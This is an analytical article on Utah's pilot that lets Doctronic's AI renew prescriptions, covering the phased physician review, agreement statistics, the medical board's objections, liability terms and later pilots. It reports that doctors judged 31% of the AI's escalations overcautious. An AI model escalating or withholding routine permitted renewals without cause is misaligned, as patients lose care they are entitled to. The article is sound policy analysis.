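State and federal laws normally let only licensed professionals authorise a prescription. In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can relax state rules for one company at a time. The office does this through what the *Utah Code* calls a regulatory mitigation agreement, which the regulator for the field must also sign. For Doctronic, that regulator was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses the state's doctors.

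In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the Division promises not to act against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions without a licence. All parties had signed the agreement by 24 October 2025, although the published text is still headed "Draft". The promise lasts 12 months and does not affect federal law or patients' right to sue. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. That makes Doctronic's authority much easier to revoke than a doctor's licence, since a doctor normally has a right to a hearing.

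### What Doctronic may renew

A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic then checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national pharmacy database, and asks her about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. If nothing looks wrong, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to her pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. Otherwise it passes the request to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

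The agreement's drug list has 192 entries, ranging from vitamin E to antidepressants and blood thinners. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and a headache medicine containing butalbital. The list leaves out controlled substances, drugs for ADHD, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. Doctronic also can't start a new treatment or change a dose.

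The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring to these exclusions. The list seems less strict than that, because it includes the diabetes drug metformin, for which the same memo considers a recent kidney test relevant.

### Three phases

Doctronic's authority grows in three steps under the signed agreement:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
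|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the fact |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Some press accounts of the phases differ from the agreement. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relays a Politico story from January, puts phase one at 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The agreement sets it at 250 patients, whatever they take. The office has since changed the test so that each group of medications moves up separately after 250 prescriptions, which makes the Becker's figure closer to the current rule. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, but under the agreement, sampling doesn't start until phase three.

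The new test is an improvement because it applies to software the principle that a trainee doctor should earn trust one task at a time. It is also slower. If the office's groups are the nine classes on the drug list, moving all of them out of phase one takes 2,250 prescriptions in total.

The groups are still very broad. The list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners for which the state later proposed extra bleeding checks. Doctronic could therefore earn the right to renew apixaban mainly by renewing aspirin. Even 250 apixaban renewals without a serious error would show only that the rate of such errors is probably below 1.2%.

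A bigger weakness is that the agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but not what scores it must reach. Doctronic can't move to phase two without the office's approval, but officials are free to decide what counts as good enough. They can also modify or cancel the pilot, though nothing in the agreement automatically returns Doctronic to the previous phase if it starts doing badly.

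### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published a data sheet covering the first five months, when doctors were still reviewing everything. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Doctronic recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one doctor thought the renewal appropriate.

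Doctors judged 69% of the cases that Doctronic passed to them to be appropriate escalations, and called the other 31% overcautious.

Doctronic recommended renewing 72 of every 100 requests. The first doctor approved about 66 of these and the second about four more, leaving two that neither approved. Doctronic escalated the other 28, and doctors thought about nine of those didn't need escalation.

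The 97% figure slightly overstates Doctronic's performance. A second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. If another doctor had also questioned 9% of the renewals that the first approved, both would have approved only about 83%. The 91% figure is a better estimate of how often one doctor would approve the system's work.

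The reviewers worked for Doctronic. Their answers could still be right, but the company wants to reach phase two, and its doctors presumably know it. The office has since started an independent review. Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, though Fierce calls the sample small. The number matters because 91 approvals out of 100 would be compatible with a true rate from about 84% to 95%.

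### Agreement and harm

Doctors sometimes disagree with each other, so they can't be expected to agree with the software every time. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. If the independent review confirms this, it would be decent evidence that Doctronic judges routine renewals about as a doctor would from the same information.

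Agreement between Doctronic and the reviewing doctor would be much weaker evidence that patients are safe, because the doctor sees the answers that Doctronic collected. If a patient forgot to mention that she has been fainting, or Doctronic never asked, both may approve the same bad renewal, and it would be recorded as agreement.

An agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. A disagreement over whether to wait for a blood test may put nobody at risk, while a missed drug interaction could send someone to hospital. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with doctors, and the ratings ran from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident by then.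 An outside test found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, but the office thought they were unlikely to harm typical users.

The absence of serious incidents is mildly reassuring, but a doctor had to authorise every prescription during those months, so it reflects the combined performance of Doctronic and its doctors. To learn about harm from the software alone, the state would have to follow patients for months after their renewals and compare them with similar people who renewed in the usual way. At launch, the state promised to track safety outcomes, whether patients keep taking their medicines, and costs. It had scheduled most of those measures for later phases, so by the three-month update it had no robust evidence of benefit.

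Doctronic could do better than ordinary care. The state's memo cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Some of those patients presumably stopped because renewing was a nuisance. A system that refuses too many renewals can also harm patients, and an agreement rate wouldn't measure that harm either.

### The medical board's demand

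On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office recommending that it suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after Doctronic went live. The members argued that each renewal needs a fresh review of the dose, side effects and possible interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without that review may stay on outdated treatment for years.

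The chair, Alan Smith, was blunter when he spoke for himself in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. He recalled the state's message as "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it."

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and invited the board to study the data with them. In a footnote, they also criticized the board members for writing their letter outside a public meeting. The board only advises the Division, so it could not overturn the refusal.

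The state's reply was reasonable for phase one, but the board's objection applies mostly to the later phases. In phase two, a doctor may discover a bad renewal after the patient has picked up the pills. In phase three, doctors will not see most renewals.

However, the board seems to have compared Doctronic with a rather idealised doctor. According to the state's memo, in many practices a covering doctor works through a queue of refill requests with limited review of each patient's recent results. Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill, in many cases for 30 days, without the prescriber's authorisation. Careful reassessment at every renewal would probably be better than Doctronic, but many patients don't get that now.

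In its memo of 6 May, the office mainly considered whether Doctronic should need a patient's full health record before renewing a prescription. It conceded that a missing record matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic handles. But a strict requirement would shut out people with no regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate the memo cites. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note their reasons if they refuse.

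It also proposed tighter rules for particular drugs. Before renewing apixaban, for example, Doctronic would have to ask about bleeding, recent use of painkillers such as ibuprofen, and planned surgery, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The patient would also need up-to-date lab results and a doctor's visit at about 90 days. These rules would partly fix the problem with aspirin, because they set limits for the dangerous drug itself, however well Doctronic handles other drugs in its class.

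Relations have since improved, and the board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals. Doctors outside Utah are still uneasy, and in June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

### Who answers for a bad renewal

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, raised the question of liability in a JAMA Health Forum commentary in March. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises her concerns, including that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system.

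The state's memo confirmed this in May. Doctronic's terms included the claim that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal, so for most patients the cap would have been $200.

Doctronic had meanwhile taken out malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's, holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. But liability insurance normally pays only what the insured company owes, so if a court had upheld the terms, the insurer might have owed an injured patient very little.

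The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. Under the terms now in its FAQ, participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and they must either insure against AI errors or set aside their own money to cover them. These terms give patients better protection than most buyers of shopping agents have.

It is harder to hold an individual accountable. A licensed doctor's name appears on every renewal, and the FAQ describes this doctor as the accountable practitioner and says the usual licensing standards are "untouched". However, in the agreement the Division promises not to enforce several of its conduct rules against a doctor who lends a name to Doctronic's renewals but never deals with the patient. An injured patient could still sue, but the doctor's licence is at much less risk than usual.

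Mello also warned of scope creep. Once a customer has accepted an AI system, its maker may be able to change it substantially without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that doctors have judged many escalations overcautious. His co-founder Matt Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system has proved safe.

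The office has to approve new drugs in writing, but the agreement expects regular updates and doesn't require a new round of full review after one. This is a problem if an update makes the system escalate less. The new version would recommend renewals that the earlier one sent to a doctor, and these are likely to be the harder ones, so the 91% figure would no longer describe it. The state has at least written that it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

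### New pilots in October

Doctronic's trial, the best-documented attempt to give software more authority in stages, was still in phase one about seven months after launch, when Fierce Healthcare reported on it. On its website, the company's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* advertises authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop", which Doctronic didn't have in phase one. The agreement's first 12 months ran out on 24 October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision by the office.

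The state widened the programme before reaching the later phases. On 5 October, it announced three more pilots and agreements letting two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, test AI tools. It also plans to use outside evaluators. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports one reason for the hurry. Intermountain's strategy chief expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035.

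Two of the new pilots hadn't started when ASCO AI in Oncology published *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) on 8 October. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, as Doctronic does and another company, Legion Health, already has permission to do. The third company, Expect Fitness, will draw up pelvic floor exercise plans, which licensed physical therapists will review at first, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

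Nolla Health's pilot goes further because its software starts treatment. Adults with mild or moderate acne can get a first prescription for a cream or gel without an office visit. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases.

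Acne cream is a sensible place to begin, since a mistake is unlikely to do lasting damage. The software also has to turn away anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne.

The rules for these newer pilots are better than Doctronic's in two respects. According to the office's FAQ, software that starts treatment must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and must never have missed a situation where it should have stopped. A severe injury to a patient also triggers an immediate return to full review by doctors. The state will still need to specify whose agreement counts, because Doctronic's results would have failed a 95% test based on the first doctor's opinion but passed it after the second's.

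### Licensing software like a doctor

Utah negotiates each of these agreements separately. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, would prefer a common standard. He told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He and several co-authors have proposed that states license clinical AI much as they license practitioners. An AI system would pass an examination, practise under supervision, and then work within a defined scope. It would face discipline if it failed to meet the required standards.

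Utah's pilots already include supervised practice and a defined scope, and the most useful addition would be an examination. Doctronic got its pilot partly because of its own study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which its treatment plans matched the clinicians' 99.2% of the time. Planning urgent care is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug she has taken for six years. With a common examination, an outside party would choose the cases, and the public could compare Doctronic with August AI.

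The idea has some official support. Utah's slides for the medical board list a physician-style licence, including a state-monitored "digital residency", as one of four long-term options. The other three rely on collaboration with doctors, clinical trials, or monitoring a product throughout its use. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have also introduced bills to license AI medical services.

A state licence wouldn't settle whether these systems need federal approval. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and questioned whether Nolla's software is a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should have reviewed. The same uncertainty applies to Doctronic, which regards its work as the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. Its executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press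 whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA told Politico that the matter was outside its purview.

The analogy with doctors is also imperfect. Any real discipline would have to fall on the company, and the licence would have to name the version that passed, then lapse or require a new test when the company changes that version.

A software licence would also need a much narrower scope than a doctor's. An American medical licence is general, so a dermatologist may legally prescribe heart drugs, and her training and good sense usually stop her from doing it badly. A sensible licence for software would be more like a contracting officer's warrant. It might permit the software to renew 12 named blood pressure drugs for adults who have had a kidney test in the past year. Utah's agreement with Doctronic is already close to this, but the licence would add a pass mark and a retest.
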